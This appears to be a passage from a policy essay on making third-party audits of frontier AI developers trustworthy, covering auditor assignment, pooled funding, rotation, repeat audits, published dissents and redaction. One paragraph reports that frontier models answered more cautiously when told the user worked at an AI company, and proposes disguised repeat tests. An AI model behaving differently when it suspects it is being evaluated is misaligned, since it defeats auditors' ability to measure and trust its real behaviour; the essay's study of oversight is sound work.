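If a third party assigned auditors, a developer could no longer choose a lenient one. An experiment in Gujarat provides good evidence for doing this in combination with central payment and repeat checks. But the factories there had fairly standard equipment, and there were dozens of firms to audit them. A frontier developer might be assigned an auditor with no experience of its systems, and would have to show its secrets to a firm it had not chosen.

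Developers could also try to influence the body that assigns auditors, since influence over it would affect every audit. A public lottery would prevent that body from matching a friendly auditor with a particular developer. But somebody would still decide which firms entered the draw and which ties disqualified them, so those decisions and the reasons for them would have to be public.

Under pooled funding, developers pay into a common fund that pays the auditors. The fund need not be large. If the six companies that signed the accord each had one audit a year at $1 million, the lowest price Brundage and colleagues suggest for a moderate level of assurance, the total would be $6 million. The main objection is that whoever controls the fund can weaken all the auditors at once. The cuts at the PCAOB show that a government can do this to an overseer, and developers acting together might press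 for low fees. Setting fees several years ahead would give auditors some protection.

### Rotation, repeat audits and published dissents

Tirole's point about long relationships supports rotating auditors. An auditor who must leave after three years has less to gain from pleasing the client, and knows that a successor will look at the same records. The objection is that new auditors take time to understand a complicated company and may miss problems while they learn. Three former SEC chairmen supported mandatory rotation before the US reform of 2002, but Congress left it out. Rotation also achieves little if the audited company picks the successor, as factories did in Gujarat, or if only two AI auditors are eligible and they take turns.

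Repeat audits have the best support among the remedies that deal directly with false findings, because they supply the independent information that Tirole's factory owner lacks. They work less well when each auditor does only a few audits. Suppose each audit has a 20% chance of being repeated, and a repeat always exposes a false finding. An auditor who falsified ten audits would be caught 89% of the time, but one who falsified three would be caught only 49% of the time. To catch the second auditor 89% of the time, the chance of a repeat would have to be over 50%.

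A second team also needs something definite to check. It can rerun a test on the same version of a model, but it may reasonably disagree with the first team about whether the developer's management takes safety seriously. Even when a test is rerun, the model could behave differently. Transluce, a non-profit AI research organisation, reported in August 2026 that frontier models tended to answer more cautiously when told that the user worked at an AI company, though the effects were small on average. Unannounced repeats that look like ordinary use would reduce this problem, much as the unannounced visits in Gujarat gave factories no time to prepare.

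Published dissents would let an auditor who disagreed with a favourable finding tell customers and insurers directly. They would also discourage silence, since an auditor who had said nothing would look bad if a colleague's warning proved right. But an auditor who expects to need the developer's cooperation next year may still keep quiet, and a dissent may contain secrets that would help an attacker.

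The second difficulty arises in Amodei's proposal, which would let evaluators at Anthropic publish their findings but let the company remove security-sensitive, legally privileged or proprietary information. The company could not remove a finding merely because it was unfavourable. Chiodo thinks any right to remove material defeats the purpose, while Edwards expects political and commercial interests to influence what the company removes. Some removals are necessary, since nobody should publish instructions for stealing a model. An outside referee could decide disputed cases, and the published version could mark each removal and give the reason.

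Similar publicity could help with capture of the overseer. If the PCAOB had to publish each finding that it dropped between the draft and the final report, with its board members' votes and reasons, investors could judge Kramer's suspicion. Firms would object that they could be blamed for findings that were mistaken. Delaying publication by a year or two and printing the firm's reply alongside each finding would partly answer that objection.
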